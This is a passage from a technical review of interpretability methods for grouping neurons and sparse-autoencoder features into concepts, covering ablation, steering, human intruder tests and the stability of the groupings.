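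The components for countries and translation were fairly specific. After Deng and colleagues ablated a country-facts component, the model still answered all the unrelated country questions and all the verb questions correctly, and had 93% accuracy on translation. Ablating translation components reduced accuracy on other translations to 83% and didn't affect the other two tasks.

### The verb failures

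Relation steering never produced a correct synonym, antonym or past tense. It worked 31% of the time for capitalisation and 81% for first letters. Tuning the steering strength separately for each relation raised accuracy on the past tense to only about 3% and left synonyms and antonyms at zero.

The successful relation components seem to promote a class of answers, such as currencies or Spanish words. Antonyms don't form such a class, because the right answer depends entirely on the verb. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model's attention layers may handle these relations instead. If so, no grouping of the features they used would be enough.

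But the verb components may also have been poor groups. Ablating them reduced accuracy to 63% on other verb questions, 64% on translation and 73% on country facts, so they contained features the model uses for other things. When relation steering failed on verbs, most outputs were nonsense or unrelated to the question, which suggests that the intervention often damaged the model.

Success also varied between verbs, from 83% for "like" to 20% for "sink" and 6% for "possess". When Deng and colleagues tried to replace "break" and "hide" with "sink" in questions about the past tense, the model answered "sought" and "slid". They think the "sink" component may represent words that begin with "s".

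### Short prompts and hand-picked components

A short prompt can easily cause this kind of mistake. "Sink" is the only word beginning with "s" in the past-tense prompt that produced its component, so a feature for "sink" and a feature for initial "s" could both fire on that token alone. Their correlation on the prompt would then be 1, regardless of what they do in other texts, which means a single word can be enough to put two features above the 0.9 threshold.

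For countries and translation, Deng and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only the features that appeared in a concept's components across several prompts. For example, the China component contains features common to the prompts about China's capital, currency and language. However, all three prompts use the same example countries and mention China once, near the end, so a feature for words beginning with "Ch" could appear in the components from all three. Prompts with more varied wording and examples would be a better check.

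Deng and colleagues also chose the components partly by their effects. Each prompt produces many components, but usually only two or three change the model's predictions much when ablated. For countries, they picked the components whose ablation changed the answer in the most sensible way. Ablating the China component replaced "Beijing" with capitals such as Madrid and Warsaw. For translation and verbs, no single component was enough, so they combined several that seemed relevant.

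The 96% success rate therefore shows that the method can find useful groups, but not that a typical component represents a concept. Deng and colleagues first tried to identify components from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the features in them, but these descriptions were often unreliable. None of the descriptions for components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain, and some components for "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's approach relies on such descriptions, so it may have the same problem. Deng and colleagues propose selecting components automatically by taking the most influential ones that overlap across all of a concept's prompts, but they haven't tested this.

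### Intersections and differences of features

Zhang and colleagues ask what a group of SAE features can express if each feature is treated as the set of tokens that activate it. If $N_i$ is the set for feature $i$, the features in a group $M$ are all active on the intersection

$$\theta_M = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i.$$

In a common type of SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of the model's activations. One boundary can't separate a concept from others that surround it, but several together can. In a two-dimensional example with artificial data, the best single feature for such a concept had an F1 of 0.41, while an intersection of seven features reached 0.89.

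Fencing a concept in works only if nothing else lies inside the fence. If $C$ is the set of the concept's examples and $X$ is the set of all inputs, some finite group of features can isolate $C$ exactly when

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{X \setminus C} = \varnothing.$$

Here $\text{Conv}(C)$ is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains $C$, and the bar means that the set of other inputs includes its boundary points. If the condition holds, suitable features could exist, but training may not find them.

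To see what intersections express in a real model, Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of features from 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The features in each pair fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, wrote a short rule describing each intersection, based on tokens inside and outside it. In a separate query, it used only the rule to pick out matching tokens from a new sample.

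The rules reached an F1 above 0.7 for 37 of the 120 intersections, or 31%. One pair was a feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs of arranging and sorting. Both fired on verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete, a concept that neither feature represents alone. The 31% may be too high, because the new samples favoured broad rules. In a related test, a rule for one feature scored 0.93 on such a sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

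Features that often fired together didn't always share a concept. The language model couldn't describe a pattern in six of the intersections, including some from features that fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

Differences did much worse than intersections. The difference $N_A \setminus N_B$ contains the tokens on which feature $A$ fires and feature $B$ doesn't. Only 1% to 4% of the rules for differences reached an F1 above 0.7, and on average the rules were no better than guessing. They accepted 34% to 41% of the tokens that activated both features, but only 27% of the tokens they were supposed to describe.

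Zhang and colleagues explain that the intersection usually contains the most typical tokens of both features, while each difference contains the less typical tokens that remain. They therefore advise against interpreting differences as features. If a "car" feature also fired on some words for roads, removing every token that activates a "road" feature wouldn't necessarily leave only words for cars.

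## How can one test that a group stands for one concept?

Calling a set of neurons "car neurons" can mean that people see cars in all the images that excite the neurons. It can also mean that the neurons respond to cars but not to roads or other things that appear with cars, or that the network uses these neurons together to recognise a car.

To test whether people see one concept, researchers have to show them the images without revealing which neurons the method grouped. To test whether a group of car neurons also responds to roads, they need images of roads without cars. To test whether the network uses the group, they have to change the neurons' activations and measure the effect on the output. A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, people might accept a mixture of car and road neurons as the single concept "traffic", even though the road neurons also respond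 to roads without cars.

### Do people see one concept?

Park and colleagues tested whether NeuroCartography's groups each stand for one concept with 244 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task showed example image patches for six neurons. In most tasks, five neurons came from one group and the sixth was an intruder, drawn at random from the rest of the network. In the others, all six were random. Workers selected the neurons that seemed to belong together, or none. They didn't know how many intruders to expect, so they couldn't rely on discarding the worst fit.

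The study used 99 sets of six neurons. Of these sets, 43% came from NeuroCartography's finished groups, 43% came from groups picked by hand, and 14% were random. The workers made 3,374 judgements, or about 34 per set.

| Measure | NeuroCartography | Hand-picked | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders accepted | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% (random sets) |
| Area under the curve | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.5 (chance) |
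| Similarity of labels | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 (labels for different sets) |

The random sets contained no group, so the 30.6% measures how readily people see patterns that aren't there. To compute the area under the curve, Park and colleagues scored each neuron by the share of workers who included it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen group member scores higher than a randomly chosen intruder. For the last measure, workers described the groups they saw, and a language model compared the descriptions by meaning, so that "dots" and "circles" would count as similar.

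This is good evidence that most of the finished groups look coherent, though workers accepted intruders almost twice as often as they did with hand-picked groups. The area under the curve may somewhat overstate coherence because it leaves out workers who saw no group. If half the workers saw no group in a set, its score would be based only on the other half.

### The missing comparison

The study doesn't show that NeuroCartography's second stage improved the groups, because it didn't test the coarse groups on their own. They might have scored just as well.

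The intruders were also too easy to spot for this purpose. InceptionV1's nine main layers have about 5,500 neurons. If a coarse group had 20 neurons and five were in the set, the chance that the intruder came from the other 15 would be about 0.3%. Across all of NeuroCartography's sets, the expected number of such intruders would be about 0.1. The workers probably never had to distinguish a car neuron from a road neuron that the first stage had grouped with it.

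A better test would draw the intruder from the same coarse group. For example, workers might see five neurons from a finished group of car neurons and one road neuron that the second stage had moved to another group. For comparison, the researchers would also split the same coarse groups at random into groups of the same sizes as the second stage's. If workers rejected intruders more often with the second stage's groups than with the random ones, the second stage would be separating concepts that people can tell apart.

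This test wouldn't have to be larger than the original. About 330 independent judgements per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 20% of intruders accepted, at the usual 5% significance level. Park and colleagues collected roughly 1,450 judgements on NeuroCartography's groups. Judgements of the same set aren't independent, though, so adding sets would help more than adding workers.

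Related intruders create a new problem, because a patch chosen for the road neuron might also contain part of a car. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found such overlap in an intruder test on a protein-structure model, even though the intruders weren't chosen to be related. The tested feature was active somewhere in the intruder in 5.8% of 5,640 trials, and for one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials. Researchers could measure how strongly the group responds to each intruder's patches and report the affected trials separately.

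The result of an intruder test also depends on which examples people see. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people found the intruder 65% of the time for 56 SAE features, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower when the examples activated the feature weakly, though still above chance. NeuroCartography's groups might also look less coherent if workers saw more than the strongest examples.

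### Does the group respond to related concepts?

Suppose one group has five car neurons and another has three car neurons and two road neurons. If every neuron responds perfectly to its own concept, these are the shares of each group that would be active:

| Photograph contains | Five car neurons | Three car and two road neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Car and road | 100% | 100% |
| Car only | 100% | 60% |
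| Road only | 0% | 40% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

Only photographs that show a car without a road, or a road without a car, reveal whether a group stands for one of them or mixes both. COCO-Stuff has plenty of photographs that show a car without a road. Researchers should also test each neuron separately, because in a group of four car neurons and one road neuron, only 20% of the group would respond to a road alone, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

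Tests in language models can have the same gap. A "Monday" feature could score well on Shafran and colleagues' detection test even if it responded just as strongly to Tuesday, because the neutral sentences were about unrelated topics. Their separate experiment on weekdays is more informative.

### Removing groups from image networks

Park and colleagues didn't ablate any groups, but they suggested, as future work, tracking a network's accuracy while removing neurons. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran an early test of this kind on other groups. They linked neurons either by the size of the weights between them or by the squared rank correlation of their activations. They then divided the neurons into groups using spectral clustering, which cuts the resulting graph where its links are weakest. To compute the correlations, they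 reduced each activation map to a single number, so the correlation-based groups ignore position, like NeuroCartography's coarse groups.

They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If $x$ is the group's score and $\mu$ is the average score of its random groups, the effect is

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu},$$

averaged over all groups. A value of 1 means no difference from random. The table shows three of their measures for groups based on activations within each layer.

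| Network | Loss of accuracy | Gap between most and least affected class | Response to one synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Removing an average group therefore did about as much damage as removing random neurons. But in all three networks, more groups than expected ranked unusually high for damage against their random counterparts, so the method did find some important groups.

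The damage was also less specific to particular classes than with random groups. This is evidence against each group serving one class, but a group could still represent one concept, since many classes share concepts such as wheels or fur. A better measure would compare the damage on images with and without the concept.

The response to a synthetic image is the most favourable result. An effect of 1.38 means that one image could excite a group about twice as strongly as it could a random group. This is partly to be expected, because the groups are made of correlated neurons. The measure also counts strong negative values as excitement, so two neurons could raise the score without ever firing on the same image.

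### Removing a cluster from a language model

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) tested clusters of neurons in GPT-2 Large. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over sentences about a concept, fed this average back into the model, and recorded one number per neuron. They then used k-means to group neurons with similar numbers. Two neurons can respond equally to one averaged vector and still fire on different texts, so this method doesn't group neurons by co-activation.

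In the main comparison, Kavuri and colleagues gave the model short biographies and checked whether it assigned more probability to masculine or feminine words, depending on the person's gender.

| Neurons removed | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 11 chosen individually for masculine words | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 11 chosen individually for feminine words | 96.5% | 2.9% |
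| "Cluster of 10" | 63.7% | 40.8% |
| "Cluster of 100" | 16.8% | 9.7% |

(It is unclear whether the numbers in the last two rows refer to neurons or to clusters, because the paper's descriptions differ.)

The individually chosen neurons affected one gender, while the clusters affected both. This difference could come from how Kavuri and colleagues selected the neurons and clusters, rather than from the clustering itself. To choose individual neurons for masculine words, they subtracted each neuron's effect on feminine words from its effect on masculine ones. They ranked clusters by their average effect on the target words, without this subtraction. They also didn't remove random clusters for comparison.

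The cluster results are also odd because the last row averages only 13%. A model that had lost all information about gender and always gave the same answer would average 50%, since it would be right for one gender and wrong for the other. Under the scoring rule that Kavuri and colleagues describe, the model must usually have picked the wrong gender, which is different from not knowing it.

Another experiment by Kavuri and colleagues shows why it matters to test unrelated inputs. Removing ten neurons chosen for hate speech cut the average probability of the correct last token in hateful sentences to about 0.0005%, below the 0.002% that a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary would give. The removal may have broken the model in general, and they report no test on ordinary sentences.

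### What to compare the damage with

Random neurons are often too weak a comparison when a group is tested by disabling it. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) disabled 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of several Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when the neurons were random, but by at least 20% when they were the most active or most highly connected ones. A group found by co-activation may contain many such neurons, so disabling it could easily do more damage than disabling a random group, even if it mixed several concepts.

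Outlier neurons can also make the results of removing a group misleading. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected neurons that responded differently to sentences and to lists of non-words, and found that removing them harmed language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that a few outliers among those neurons could explain the damage, even if the models have no "language network".

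A fairer comparison uses other groups found by the same method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for broad domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Removing the neurons for language lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks. Removing the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. An equivalent test for cars and roads would remove each group in turn and measure the damage on images with only a car and images with only a road.

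How researchers remove a neuron also matters. Setting it to zero, or to its average, can create a combination of activations that the network would not normally produce, and this combination may cause the damage rather than the loss of the neuron. The 2026 experiment mainly replaced each activation with its value on an alternative input. The pattern was the same with all three methods, which makes it more convincing.

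### Redundancy

If several neurons do the same job, removing one may have no visible effect. Shilov and colleagues studied this in their group of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, so that those neurons couldn't compensate. They then removed every possible combination of the six and measured how much the model's prediction changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

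| Removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Neurons 11888 and 3846 | 0.65 |
| Neurons 11888, 3846 and 14182 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The effects of removing each of the six neurons separately add up to about 0.1 at most, while removing all six together has an effect of 4.5. Testing the neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. The difference between the two results is good evidence that the neurons work as a unit, because each can make up for the loss of another.

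A large effect from removing a whole group doesn't by itself show that the group stands for one concept. In a group of seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so removing the whole group would have shown little about the other six.

Redundancy can also hide the importance of a whole group. If NeuroCartography's second stage divided ten car neurons into two groups of five, the network might still recognise cars with either group removed. Removing both would show whether one had been compensating for the other.

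### Would the method find the same groups again?

A group is less convincing if it disappears when the method runs again with different random numbers, a different sample of images or a slightly different threshold. To measure this, researchers can compare two groupings of the same neurons using the Rand index, which is the share of neuron pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart.

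With many small groups, almost any two groupings agree on most pairs. For example, if two methods each divide 500 neurons at random into 100 groups of five, their expected Rand index is 0.98. The adjusted Rand index, which *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) uses to compare clusterings, corrects for this:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]},$$

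where $E[\text{RI}]$ is the value expected by chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose one run groups five neurons as {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and another as {A, B} and {C, D, E}. The two runs agree on whether to group a pair together for 6 of the 10 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.6. Chance would give 0.52, so the adjusted index is 0.17.

NeuroCartography uses random shuffles and samples, so its groups can change between runs. For example, if two neurons have a 64% chance of sharing a bucket in the first stage, two independent runs would give different results for that pair 46% of the time. Park and colleagues varied the settings, but they didn't report an agreement score or repeat the method with new random numbers.

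Finer groups may be less stable. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) repeatedly clustered the same neurons from mouse visual cortex, using the same data and changing only the random starting point. The results became extremely sensitive to the starting point as the number of clusters grew from 5 to 60. If artificial neurons behave similarly, a coarse group could be reliable even when its subdivisions aren't.

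Stable overall results don't guarantee stable groups. Shilov and colleagues' groups explained almost the same share of new prompts as of the prompts used to find them, and the same six levels of detail worked best on both. Yet they report that the groups are sensitive to the data and to the level of detail. Hod and colleagues got broadly similar average scores with 8, 12 and 16 clusters, but this doesn't show that the same neurons stayed together.

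A group that mixes two concepts can still be stable. If cars and roads appear together throughout a dataset, running the method separately on each half of the images could produce the same mixed group twice. Repeating the grouping on photographs of cars in showrooms and fields would be a stricter test.
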